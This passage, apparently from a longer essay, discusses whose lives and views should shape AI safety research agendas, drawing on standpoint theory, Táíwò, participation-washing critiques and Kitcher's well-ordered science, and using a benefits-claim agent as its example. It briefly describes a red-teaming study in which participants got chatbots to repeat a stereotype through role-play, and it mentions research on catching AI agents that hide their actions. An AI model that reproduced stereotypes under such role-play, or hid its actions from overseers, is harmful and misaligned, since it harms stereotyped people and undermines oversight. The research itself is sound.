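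These are all sensible things to test, but they leave some people out. The official SNAP payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits. Officials separately track cases in which the agency wrongly turned a family away, but neither figure includes people who gave up before applying. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, cite a finding that 27 percent of people who probably qualified for SNAP but weren't receiving it named stigma as a barrier.

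The group shouldn't try to guess what such people would ask. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who weren't on benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for accuracy. An easy way to start is to read what claimants have already written. Kersing (2026) describes a "Black Book of Welfare Abuses", a collection of benefit recipients' bad experiences that a Rotterdam city committee discussed in 2021. One recipient told the committee that benefits seemed like "a trap you fall into".

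The group could then interview people, as Jo and colleagues did with ten SNAP applicants whom the programme had rejected at least once. They showed each participant a sample rejection letter and let them ask an AI assistant about it or their own experiences. Some participants had felt that caseworkers treated them like criminals, and participants expected to feel less watched with an AI and so freer to talk. A safety group that assumed claimants would mainly fear the software would have missed this. But all ten came from a Reddit forum and nine had a degree, so they were probably more comfortable with software than most applicants. The group would also need to find people who had given up on the online form.

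The questions in this table are invented, though the ones about income and fraud reflect difficulties that Jo and colleagues describe.

| What a claimant might ask | Assumption it exposes | What the group could test |
|---|---|---|
| What if I don't know my income yet? | Applicants can answer correctly when the agent asks. | Accuracy with applicants whose hours change weekly or who have lost a payslip |
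| Will you hold this against me? | It is always good if people tell the agent more. | Whether honest extra details set off fraud checks |
| Can I stop and come back? | Unfinished applications contain no failures. | How many of the people who gave up were eligible |
| Who can undo this? | Control of the agent means the agency's control. | How long a claimant needs to reverse a wrongful closure |

The last question matters most for AI safety in the narrow sense. Research on control is usually about whether a system's developers or operators can stop it. An agent that obeys a benefits agency perfectly can still close the wrong case, and the claimant may be the first to notice.

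### Deciding which failures make the list

The group now has perhaps twenty possible failures and can test only six. If its ten members vote, a failure that only one of them understands will get one vote and go untested. Fazelpour and Fleisher call this *perspectival homogenization*, which happens when some part of developing or evaluating an AI system suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. They distinguish three stages at which disagreement can help.

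At the *antecedent* stage, before the work begins, the group decides whether disagreement is likely to be useful and whose views it needs. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against filling places by demographic category, and suggest working with leaders and experts from the communities concerned. Here the group might work with a claimants' organisation that has spent years on appeals.

At the *process* stage, members should hear one another's reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk because she knows of another dataset that someone could combine with a system's output. If her colleagues see only her score, they may dismiss it as an outlier. Long debates take time and cause friction, so a group might have people exchange written reasons instead, or choose who discusses what with whom. It could also reserve two of its six tests for failures that got few votes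 but have a strong argument behind them.

At the *outcomes* stage, the group records what its members disagreed about and why. If half of them thought the list left out the worst failure, readers of the results should be less confident that the agent is safe. Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every minority view deserves to survive, which is another reason to record the arguments along with the votes.

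### What would show that it added nothing?

The group needs something to compare its results with. It could ask a second technical team to spend the same number of hours extending the default list from published papers and complaint logs, without starting from claimants' lives. People who didn't know where each test came from would then judge how serious its findings were. The exercise would have added nothing if the second team thought of the same failures, or if the tests based on claimants' questions found less serious problems than the tests they replaced.

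The group would also need to compare some findings with results from human caseworkers. In the opening example, 100 of 1,000 eligible applicants gave up. If 80 in 1,000 give up when a caseworker takes the application, the agent accounts for only about 20 of the 100. The wrongful rejections on the group's original list might then be the bigger problem, unless caseworkers make just as many. Luck could also affect the results of a single round of six tests, so the group should repeat the comparison on several systems before drawing a general conclusion.

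AI developers have tried parts of this method, but the best-documented attempts didn't include such a comparison. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes meetings that Google researchers had run since 2019 with outside experts on education, law and social justice, and cites Harding and Collins in support of the approach. In one case, technical teams wanted the roundtable to approve methods for estimating users' demographic characteristics to test products for fairness. The members asked whether people could trust a big technology company with such data at all.

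That is a good example of a question exposing an assumption. But Smith-Loud and colleagues based their account on their own reflections and meeting notes. They say teams could respond by changing datasets or dropping harmful uses, but they don't count how often teams did so or compare these teams with others. The roundtable had no veto over products, and its members were mostly professors and research directors who spoke about affected communities from professional as well as personal experience.

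Amsterdam did measure a result, but not the one needed here. Its Smart Check program labelled benefit applications as worth investigating or not. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, staff checked its output during a pilot from April to July 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city corrected ethnic bias in early tests and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The city ran the pilot anyway and found that the program was still biased. City councillors agreed to stop it in April 2024, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

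The recipients were right to have doubts, but the city had asked them about a program for deciding whom to investigate. Researchers who started from the recipients' lives might have asked a different question, such as why people who qualify for benefits don't get them. The pilot can't show whether that would have led to better research.

Newer frameworks could make a proper trial easier. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that affected communities have few ways to shape what AI evaluations measure. *CIRCLE* (2026) sets out stages for linking the concepts that matter to these communities to specific tests, and treats people who try out a system as experts on their own situation.

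### Whose lives, and for which problems?

Harding gives no rule for choosing whose lives to start from. She says no single life is ideal and recommends learning from everyone whom society marginalises in different ways, which a group with money for only twenty interviews can't do. She also concedes in a note that scientists can't step outside history to see which starting point is best. But a group can follow Cormick's proposal and record which starting points led to tests that found real failures. For its first project, it could divide the interviews among people whom the agent rejected, people who gave up and caseworkers who correct its mistakes.

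But that only helps once the group has chosen a system to study. By picking a benefits agent, the group has already decided to start from the lives of claimants rather than, say, warehouse workers whose shifts an AI system assigns. The record of past tests won't help much with this choice until the group has studied several kinds of system. The group could at least write down which other systems it considered and why it passed over them.

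Strong reflexivity can also become a ritual. Researchers in some fields now publish *positionality statements*, which describe their backgrounds and how these might affect their work. Smith-Loud and colleagues include a short one explaining that they work on ethics at a large AI company and see the roundtable as a counterweight to their own perspective. Their statement helps explain the roundtable, but another group could copy it without changing how it does research. A statement is more useful if it names a decision, such as "None of us has claimed benefits, and our first plan left out people who gave up." Naming a decision also spares researchers from having to reveal a disability or their sexuality when it has no bearing on the work.

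The method probably has least to offer on purely technical problems. Harding disagrees, arguing that even physicists never study electrons untouched by human concerns, because they inherit concepts from earlier scientists. That may be true, but it doesn't show that starting from a marginalised person's life would suggest a better question about electrons. Fazelpour and Fleisher think social differences may matter little for routine tasks, though they expect varied expertise to help with difficult technical ones, such as testing whether a model could assist with a biological attack. That is a reason to include a biologist, whether or not the biologist is marginalised.

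A group proving a theorem about a training method could reasonably spend a day on Harding's steps and stop if they turned up nothing. It should spend longer on them when choosing which technical problem to work on. The claimant who asks who can reopen a wrongly closed claim has no special knowledge of how to build an agent whose actions can be undone, but her question gives engineers a reason to try to build one.

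## Does including people from marginalised groups correct the agenda?

A safety group that liked the claimant's question about wrongly closed cases might want her on its advisory board, but it would probably never meet her. It would more likely meet a law professor of the same race as many claimants and ask him to speak for them.

### Who gets into the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a phone call with Helen, a journalist who had given up on a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. She offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor and hadn't grown up in the sort of poor neighbourhood she had in mind, so she was deferring to him about an experience neither of them had had.

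His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Standpoint theorists are right that marginalised people have some advantages in knowing, and that research should reflect this.
2. Decisions made in a few rooms, such as newsrooms and conference rooms, affect many people outside them. Getting into those rooms usually takes some earlier advantage.
3. So the members of a marginalised group who get in tend to differ from the rest of the group in the very ways that helped them get in.
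4. If everyone else in the room defers to them, the group's most advantaged members gain control of its agenda, which is elite capture.
5. The people who defer also get an excuse for not working out what to do themselves.

Táíwò uses his own life to illustrate the selection. A 1965 change in American immigration law let in more people from outside Europe and favoured skilled workers. His parents qualified, and their income and education helped him get into advanced classes and then university. By his figures, about 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. He thinks that if he had grown up where Helen imagined, the two of them probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

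How much this matters depends on the harm. Being a Harvard professor didn't protect Latanya Sweeney from the arrest advertisement, and it helped her investigate. A professor is a much worse guide to what happens when a city freezes someone's benefits, because professors earn enough that they have probably never needed them.

### Testing the water in Flint

Táíwò's alternative is a "constructive" approach, building institutions that gather information and are accountable to people who aren't in the room yet. His example is Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. Within a month, residents were complaining about the water's colour and smell. The state's environmental agency had fifty trained scientists and insisted the water was safe. According to Táíwò, it later doctored a report by leaving out two contaminated samples, which kept the measured lead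 within federal limits.

Residents of Flint, Michigan, found scientists with their own laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the state's environmental agency wrong about the water. Táíwò writes that they needed "the lead out of their water", not someone to understand how it felt to be poisoned. Getting it out took years of further campaigning. When he wrote in 2020, the city was finishing replacing its pipes and Michigan was agreeing to a $600 million settlement. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch in water supply was Black, like many of the residents, but that hadn't helped them.

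Flint's residents knew something was wrong with their water, but they needed laboratories to identify the lead, which has no colour or smell in water. An AI equivalent might be a claimants' association with its own data scientist. Its job would be harder, because anyone can collect tap water, but only the city has the fraud program's risk scores. The association would need a legal right to see them.

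### Fellowships, conferences and red teams

MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* tracks gender and race, which helps check whether selection is fair. But gender and race are only proxies for experience, and a fellowship could match the population on both and still admit nobody who had ever depended on a benefits office. In an early survey of former fellows, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, every respondent had at least a bachelor's degree. A degree is a sensible thing to look for in technical researchers, but looking for one makes the fellowship a poor way to hear from people who never went to university.

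Conferences exclude still more people, since speakers usually need a paper, travel money and sometimes a visa. Táíwò points out that prisoners can't attend campus discussions about freedom. Similarly, a man jailed over a false face-recognition match can't join a panel on face recognition while he is in jail.

Advisory boards and research projects tend to find people through organisations and friends. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outsiders and interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One also made cold calls, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests".

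In red-teaming, the problem is instead a lack of authority. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, reports that much of this work falls to students, recent graduates and women with little authority in their companies. One interviewee said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. These women are included, but somebody else decides what to test and whether to release the model.

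Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited red-teamers for their experience of a harm. All 20 had studied at South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates are stereotyped as second-rate. They tried to get chatbots to repeat the stereotype. One asked a chatbot to play her best friend and say whether she should still go on a blind date with such a graduate. Of 82 attempts, 52 succeeded. Participants drew on discrimination they had faced or feared, but the study had no comparison group from elite universities, so it is unclear how much their experience added. The researchers had also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which was right but probably excluded some of the people the stereotype had hurt most.

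### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people for show, or to win acceptance for something it already meant to do. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label training images are doing work, often with little pay or credit, while those who attend a workshop are being consulted. Participation as justice requires a long partnership in which communities help decide whether to build a model at all, as *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) puts it.

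Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) note in *Power to the People?* that someone can be included in a group without ever voting, writing or acting. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who studied citizen participation in the 1960s and called participation that leaves power where it was "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". They add that the people left out are usually the worst-off, such as those who can't read well or have no spare time.

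One of the cases Birhane and colleagues discuss shows that participants can change what a field studies. Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, set out to build machine translation for African languages that researchers had neglected. Members voted on meeting agendas and could take any role, and one project produced 46 benchmarks covering 39 languages. But its members ran the research themselves, which is very different from advising a company. Birhane and colleagues worry that companies could still take most of the profit from such work. In another of their cases, Māori speakers guarded against this by refusing to hand over 300 hours of recordings they had made and labelled.

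Ordinary companies involve people much less. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners. While 28 percent said their system affected the general public, only 4 percent had involved the public in developing it. Similarly, 32 percent said their system affected people who don't use it, and 11 percent had involved such people. Most outside involvement consisted of testing prototypes or usability, and by then managers had usually decided what the system was for. None of the ten practitioners they interviewed described choosing a system's objectives with the people it would affect. The sample came mostly from a paid online panel and concerns commercial products, so it provides little direct evidence about safety research groups.

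Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined 22 documents from three American cases to see what happens to people's objections. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program to score families when someone reports suspected child abuse. The county wrote that it had prioritised community engagement and held six meetings about the project. The outside "stakeholders" in its records were people like caseworkers, service providers and a judge. Families whom the program might score don't appear as participants in any of the documents. Pandey and Saxena call this kind of filtering the "legibility trap", in which agencies record what fits their forms, such as the number of meetings, and lose objections that don't fit, such as the claim that the system shouldn't exist.

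Their Detroit case is less convincing. In 2020 Tawana Petty told the city council that Detroit was using face recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena think the council treated a charge of racial injustice as a mere preference that it could outweigh. Perhaps it did, but a council can also understand an argument and reject it. In a majority-Black city, many of those crime victims will be Black too. Petty was also able to make her case before the council decided, whereas the families in Allegheny County seem never to have been asked.

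Oakland did better. Its council has to consider a privacy commission's advice and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before the city can acquire surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena credit a power to refuse that was written into law in advance, a commission independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city and yearly reviews. But the commission can only make recommendations, so it has less power than they suggest. Its nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents from them.

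### What it costs to be asked

*Epistemic Exploitation* (Berenstain, 2016) describes another problem, which can arise even when the listeners are sincere. Epistemic exploitation occurs when privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about oppression. The work is usually unpaid and tiring, and refusing it is risky. In Berenstain's example, a stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells the stranger not to. Amina's companion asks why she was so rude. She can give him a history lesson she has no energy for, or decline and look like the stereotype of an angry Black woman.

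Institutions do this too. Berenstain describes universities that put the same few academics of colour on committee after committee, often without changing anything. Even when the listeners learn something, the speaker has lost time. If a Black safety researcher spends every Friday explaining racial bias to her colleagues, she has a fifth less time for her own research, which may be about something else.

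Berenstain doesn't object to people freely choosing to explain. Paying them helps make explaining a choice, but doesn't guarantee that it is one. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that employees may not be able to turn down red-teaming work. It also warns that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative.

The Korean red-teamers had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them $38 for a session of two hours or more. Afterwards they were more distressed and thought less well of their group's standing, though their own self-esteem hadn't changed significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them. But 14 of the 20 wanted more time to attack the chatbots, and some felt empowered by protecting others. The study had no comparison group doing an equally demanding task, so it can't show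 how much of the distress came from the stereotypes. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study in which people reflected on their own experiences before labelling offensive posts, recommends treating the emotional labour as a real burden on workers. A safety group can reduce that burden by reading what people have already published before asking anyone to repeat it.

### Is one unrepresentative voice better than none?

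Members of a marginalised group also disagree with each other. Two of the 20 Korean participants said the stereotype made them very uncomfortable, and two said it didn't bother them at all. A company that invited only one person wouldn't know whether others in the group shared that person's view. Inviting more people helps only if they bring the relevant understanding. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that hiring more data labellers from a marginalised group doesn't help if those labellers have had no chance to develop the standpoint.

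Táíwò grants that deference is "often an improvement on the epistemic procedure that preceded it", though he considers that a very low bar. One researcher interviewed by Kim, Balloli and colleagues regretted leaving a group out of a project and said that even a small, biased sample would have been better than nothing.

Whether including people from marginalised groups corrects a safety group's agenda depends on what the safety group asks them to do. Suppose 75 percent of a city's benefits claimants think frozen payments are the worst thing about its fraud-detection program. Among claimants with degrees, who tend to have more savings, only 30 percent think so, and the rest worry more about privacy. The safety group recruits five claimants, all with degrees.

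- If the five vote on which problem matters more, frozen payments will win only about 16 percent of the time. Recruiting more graduates would make this worse.
- If each of them instead adds their biggest worry to a list, there is an 83 percent chance that frozen payments will be on it. If only 1 engineer in 20 would have named the problem, a list from five engineers would include it about 23 percent of the time.

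Even unrepresentative people can be very useful for suggesting problems, but a group shouldn't rely on them to rank problems for everyone else. Bright's majority-vote account would require the group to find out what most claimants think, and for that it would need a representative survey.

Hearing from unrepresentative people can still be worse than hearing from no one if it stops a group from looking further. A company that hears about privacy from its five graduates might decide that it understands claimants and cancel its plans to interview others. It could then blame its advisers for what it missed. Táíwò warns about shedding responsibility in this way.

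### Did anything change?

*Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI, counts a project only if its documents show a way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions. This is a good minimum, but people may never use the influence they have on paper. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger" that links each contribution to a specific change in the system and to a test that anyone can rerun on later versions. It would also let authorised community members pause some features, and reward contributors whose tests remain useful. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban projects and hasn't yet tried it in a working system.

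A ledger like this would make it harder for a company to claim influence that nobody had. But it could fall into the legibility trap, because when people persuade a company not to build something, there is no system to link their contribution to. The ledger would therefore also need to include decisions to drop a project.

A safety group could write down its research priorities, budget and planned questions before its advisers arrive, then compare them with the ones it has a year later.

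| What to compare | Token inclusion | Real influence |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | The advisers' problems appear under "other concerns". | Some of them displace projects the group had planned. |
| Budget | A new project gets 1 percent of the money. | It gets enough money and staff to produce an answer. |
| Published questions | Papers thank the advisers and ask what the group always asked. | Papers ask questions that came from the advisers. |

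Agendas change for other reasons, such as a new funder, so the group should also keep a record of who proposed each change and why. Good advisers will sometimes be wrong, so the group can reject a proposal, but it should explain its reasons in writing. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) goes further and recommends paid community bodies with authority over which evaluations come first and what a system must achieve before release. That would prevent a company from ignoring its advisers, provided it couldn't remove them for disagreeing.

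None of these studies measured whether an AI safety group's agenda changed after people from marginalised groups joined. The best evidence that newcomers can change a field's questions comes from other fields. In archaeology, for example, women studied small stone tools, but their colleagues largely overlooked the results. A changed agenda may not be a better one, either. The group could say that sharing control over its research had helped it find neglected harms only if the advisers' projects uncovered more serious harms than the projects they replaced. It might still have other reasons to share control, such as fairness to the people who live with the results.

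## Should the public help decide what AI safety research studies?

One reason to give everyone a say in research, including people with no special knowledge of any harm, is that it is fair to those who live with the results. Philip Kitcher gives the best-known version of this idea in *Organizing Inquiry* and the chapter after it, both from his 2001 book on science and democracy. He calls science *well-ordered* when its priorities match those that representative citizens would choose after learning from experts and from one another.

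### An imaginary meeting

Kitcher compares his citizens to a family with a free evening. If they vote straight away, they may miss an option that only one of them knows about, or pick something that another can't stand. If they first explain what they want and why, they may end up with a different plan. His citizens would set a research agenda in much the same way:

1. They learn what each line of research could achieve and revise their preferences. Kitcher calls the results "tutored" preferences.
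2. They explain these preferences to one another and draw up a list of the outcomes they want, with a weight for each, trying not to leave anyone badly underrepresented. If they can't agree on a list, they vote, if possible only among lists that everyone accepts as fair.
3. Experts with no personal stake estimate the chance that each project would deliver those outcomes.
4. A neutral arbitrator combines the weights with the chances and works out the best set of projects for each possible budget, within moral limits that the citizens have agreed on.
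5. The citizens choose a budget and an agenda, by majority vote if necessary.

Scientists then do the research as efficiently as the moral limits allow, and the citizens repeat the same steps to decide how to use the results.

Suppose the citizens give 100 points to a reliable way of catching AI agents that hide what they are doing, and 30 points to a way of preventing wrongful denials of benefits. The two projects cost the same, and there is only enough money for one. If experts give the first a 20 percent chance of success and the second an 80 percent chance, the first is worth 20 points and the second 24, so the arbitrator picks the second. If the experts gave the first a 40 percent chance, it would be worth 40 points and the arbitrator would pick it instead. The citizens don't need to understand how either project works, but the result depends heavily on which experts they trust.

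If the arbitrator had more money, they would usually divide it among several methods. When Kitcher's dog Bertie escaped, it would have been a mistake for all four family members to search the most likely route together. Similarly, a field shouldn't assign everyone to its most promising method.

Kitcher offers this meeting as a standard for judging how people actually set agendas. He doesn't expect anyone to hold it, and he thinks trying to run it for a whole population would probably be a terrible idea.

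He rejects a simple majority vote, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because people's untutored preferences often rest on impulse or ignorance. Voters would tend to choose quick benefits and fashionable topics over research whose value needs explaining. He also rejects rule by experts, whether scientists decide alone ("internal elitism") or with their funders ("external elitism").

Defenders of elitism say that funders have to please the public anyway, because companies need customers and politicians need votes. Kitcher replies that nobody may bother to please a small minority spread thinly across many electoral districts, and that companies can often make more money by changing what people want. The defenders' best argument is that informing citizens properly would take far too long, and that anything quicker would amount to a vote by the uninformed. Kitcher admits that he lacks the evidence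 to refute this and says people should try some schemes before giving up. That is reasonable, but he hasn't shown that real citizens would choose better than experts do.

### A say without special knowledge

At Kitcher's meeting, a benefits claimant and her landlord each have a seat because they are citizens. The claimant doesn't have to show that she knows more than an engineer about anything. This avoids having to work out who has an epistemic advantage on which subjects, but it means her vote counts for no more than her landlord's, even on a harm that only she has suffered.

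A majority can overlook harm to a minority. If 0.5 percent of the population speak a dialect that dictation software mishears, a random panel of 100 people has a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them. A speaker who is chosen still has to persuade dozens of panelists who have never had the problem.

Kitcher sees this danger and thinks early neglect can perpetuate itself. He illustrates this with a story about contraception that he says may not be true. Suppose women would have preferred a pill for men, men would have preferred a pill for women, and researchers followed the men's preference. By the time somebody asks the women, the female pill has had years of development, so a male pill would cost more or have worse side effects. Many women may then choose the female pill, though they would have preferred the male one at the same cost. Something similar could happen in AI safety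 if researchers build their first tests in English. They can base each new English test on earlier ones, but they have to start the first Yoruba test from almost nothing, so it will look like poor value.

Kitcher's approach and standpoint theory can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. People close to a harm are good at getting it onto the list of problems to study, but a representative panel has a better claim to rank that list on everyone's behalf. If the panel ranked only the problems AI companies gave it, it might never hear about the dialect.

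### Who decides now?

AI companies choose most of the safety research they pay for. Foundations decide which outside projects to support, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have their own research agendas. Experts also publish joint statements, such as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an April meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, prepared a draft that drew on existing agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and the participants commented on it over several rounds. The final version covers technical research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It leaves out research on policy.

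After a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, the organisers published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its priorities include work of the kind that critics accuse AI safety of neglecting, such as stopping software that makes fake nude images of real people, studying chatbots' effects on mental health and testing whether models are safe in many languages. So experts can broaden their agenda without a public vote. But the document justifies the work on fake nudes and mental health largely by pointing to a rise in abuse and to suicides involving chatbots, so these problems gained prominence after people had suffered.

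The contributors came from companies, universities, governments and civil society groups, a much wider range than any one laboratory's staff. But ordinary citizens don't comment or vote at any stage of the process they describe, so in Kitcher's terms it is closer to external elitism than to a citizens' meeting. The 2026 document also sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, such as biological weapons and child safety, without ranking the areas. A funder with limited money has to rank them, and citizens' values matter most in that decision.

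### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, according to Anthropic's announcement. The researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the resulting "constitution" (*C3AI*, 2025).

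*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as or better than the one trained on Anthropic's own, but cautions that the process is a kind of majority rule. Even so, the research produced a principle that supports one minority. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added this principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The effect of any single principle on a model's behaviour was less clear. *C3AI* noted that researchers hadn't yet studied how closely such models follow particular principles.

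Citizens' panels have discussed broader questions. Eleven randomly selected people followed events around Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 and wrote recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss European policy on AI.

Those exercises were about policy and the behaviour of AI models. Ranking research projects is harder. Anyone can decide whether a chatbot should respect disabled people, but few can judge whether interpretability is more promising than some other way of catching a deceptive model. A panel on research would do better to rank outcomes, as Kitcher's citizens do, and ask experts how likely each project is to lead to them.

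### What would Americans choose?

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Other polls suggest much less alarm. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general.

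| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. | 73% |
| YouGov | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race. | 41% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI. | 27% |
| Jain | AI is one of their top two issues. | 6% |

These results are compatible. People can worry about a disaster that they consider unlikely, and they can expect one without wanting politicians to deal with it first. Jain's figures imply that only about 2 percent of voters both think extinction is likely and put AI among their top two issues. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when the pollster offers one, as 37 percent did in a recent Pew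 survey, but that the overall direction was the same in all five.

Is extinction an elite concern, then? If that means that only elites worry about it, the polls refute it. Even people who have worked in the technology industry were hardly more worried than Americans in general in YouGov's survey, at 43 percent against 41. (Comparing people by income and education would be a better test.)

A critic could make the weaker claim that elites give extinction an unusually high *priority*. The 6 percent figure fits this, but it covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't suggest that voters would put biased software first either. YouGov's survey supports the claim better, because about twice as many people were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (84 percent) and privacy (83 percent) as about the end of the human race. Still, someone who is somewhat concerned about privacy and very concerned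 about extinction counts once under each, so those figures don't show whether people would rather fund work on privacy or on extinction.

The critic could also say that the public got the worry from elites. This may be partly true, since Quinnipiac ran its poll after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. But people get most of their beliefs about technology from others who know more about it. The worry's origin and popularity don't show whether it is correct.

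Public opinion also shifts quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent for liberals but was almost unchanged for conservatives, at 44 percent. A research agenda based on polls could end up reflecting party politics.

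Gender seems to matter less, at least for some risks. Pew found differences between male and female AI experts that were mostly minimal among the general public, though it didn't compare men's and women's views on extinction. For the concerns it did compare, adding women to a group of AI experts would probably change the group's priorities more than adding women to a panel of ordinary citizens would change the panel's.

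Differences between countries could matter more. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of what AI will do. In a 32-country Ipsos survey from 2026, people in Europe and North America were similarly more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. An American panel might therefore ask for more caution than a global panel.

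Polls hint at which research topics the public might favor. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents, which suggests they might put misuse ahead of loss of control. It also found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and such standards would need good tests. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. If these views survived a proper briefing, the public might want more research on misuse than AI conferences now publish. Silva and Oduro found only one safety paper mainly about biological risk, so an informed public might tell the field to take catastrophe *more* seriously.

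But funders can't use polls like these to divide up a research budget. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that her team wouldn't use even the term "algorithmic bias" with the general public, and that around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions about AI. Kitcher wants to know what people would say once someone had explained the options to them.

### Neutral experts and interested ones

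Kitcher excludes experts who have a stake in the answer from doing that explaining, but the people who know most about the strongest AI models work for the companies that build them, and many own shares. In a footnote he grants that the best-qualified people may all have an interest, and says his ideal experts would have the same knowledge without the same interests. That works in a thought experiment, but a real panel would have to hear from company researchers, outside evaluators and critics, and report how far their estimates differed.

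Experts can also oversell their research. Kitcher's example is the Human Genome Project, whose supporters told Congress it would lead to medical breakthroughs. He expected the main short-term practical result to be a flood of genetic tests, many for conditions that doctors could do little about, while the scientists' deeper motive was to understand biology. An AI company could similarly present work that improves its products as safety research, and a campaign group could exaggerate a harm to win a grant.

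Public distrust only partly protects a panel from manipulation. According to Quinnipiac, 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a panel might resist a sales pitch, but it might also ignore a company researcher who was right. Organisers could check for manipulation by having different teams of experts brief three similar panels. Similar rankings would be reassuring, but if each panel repeated its own briefers' views, the funder would have learned more about the briefers than about the public.

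Urgency is a smaller problem than it seems, because people's views about which outcomes matter should change more slowly than the best methods for achieving them. A panel may need months, and a new model can make a project obsolete in weeks, so the panel could set the weights for these outcomes once a year and researchers could choose projects in the meantime. Experts have so far revised the Singapore Consensus on the same yearly schedule. Funders could also reserve some money for emergencies.

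A company might object that it is spending its own money. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that if people have a right to their property, they should decide within limits how to use it, whatever a majority prefers. *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science* similarly argues that Kitcher paid too little attention to the commercialization of research. The public's claim to a say is strongest where taxpayers fund the work, as with Britain's £100 million taskforce. It is weaker where a company funds its own research, although a government can still require the company to study a danger its product creates for other people.

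### People who can't vote

Kitcher considered including everyone on Earth in the deliberation but decided against it. He doubted that people without shared democratic ideals could deliberate together, and he thought that representatives who learned to do so might no longer speak for the people they came from. He preferred to let only citizens of the society funding the research vote, once they had learned what outsiders need. By 2011 he had widened the ideal to a conversation that includes "all human points of view" (quoted by Jung, Kaiser and Seide).

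The earlier version would suit AI safety poorly, because a handful of countries build the strongest models but everyone is exposed to the risks. A Kenyan data worker, for example, would have to rely on a panel in California having read about her.

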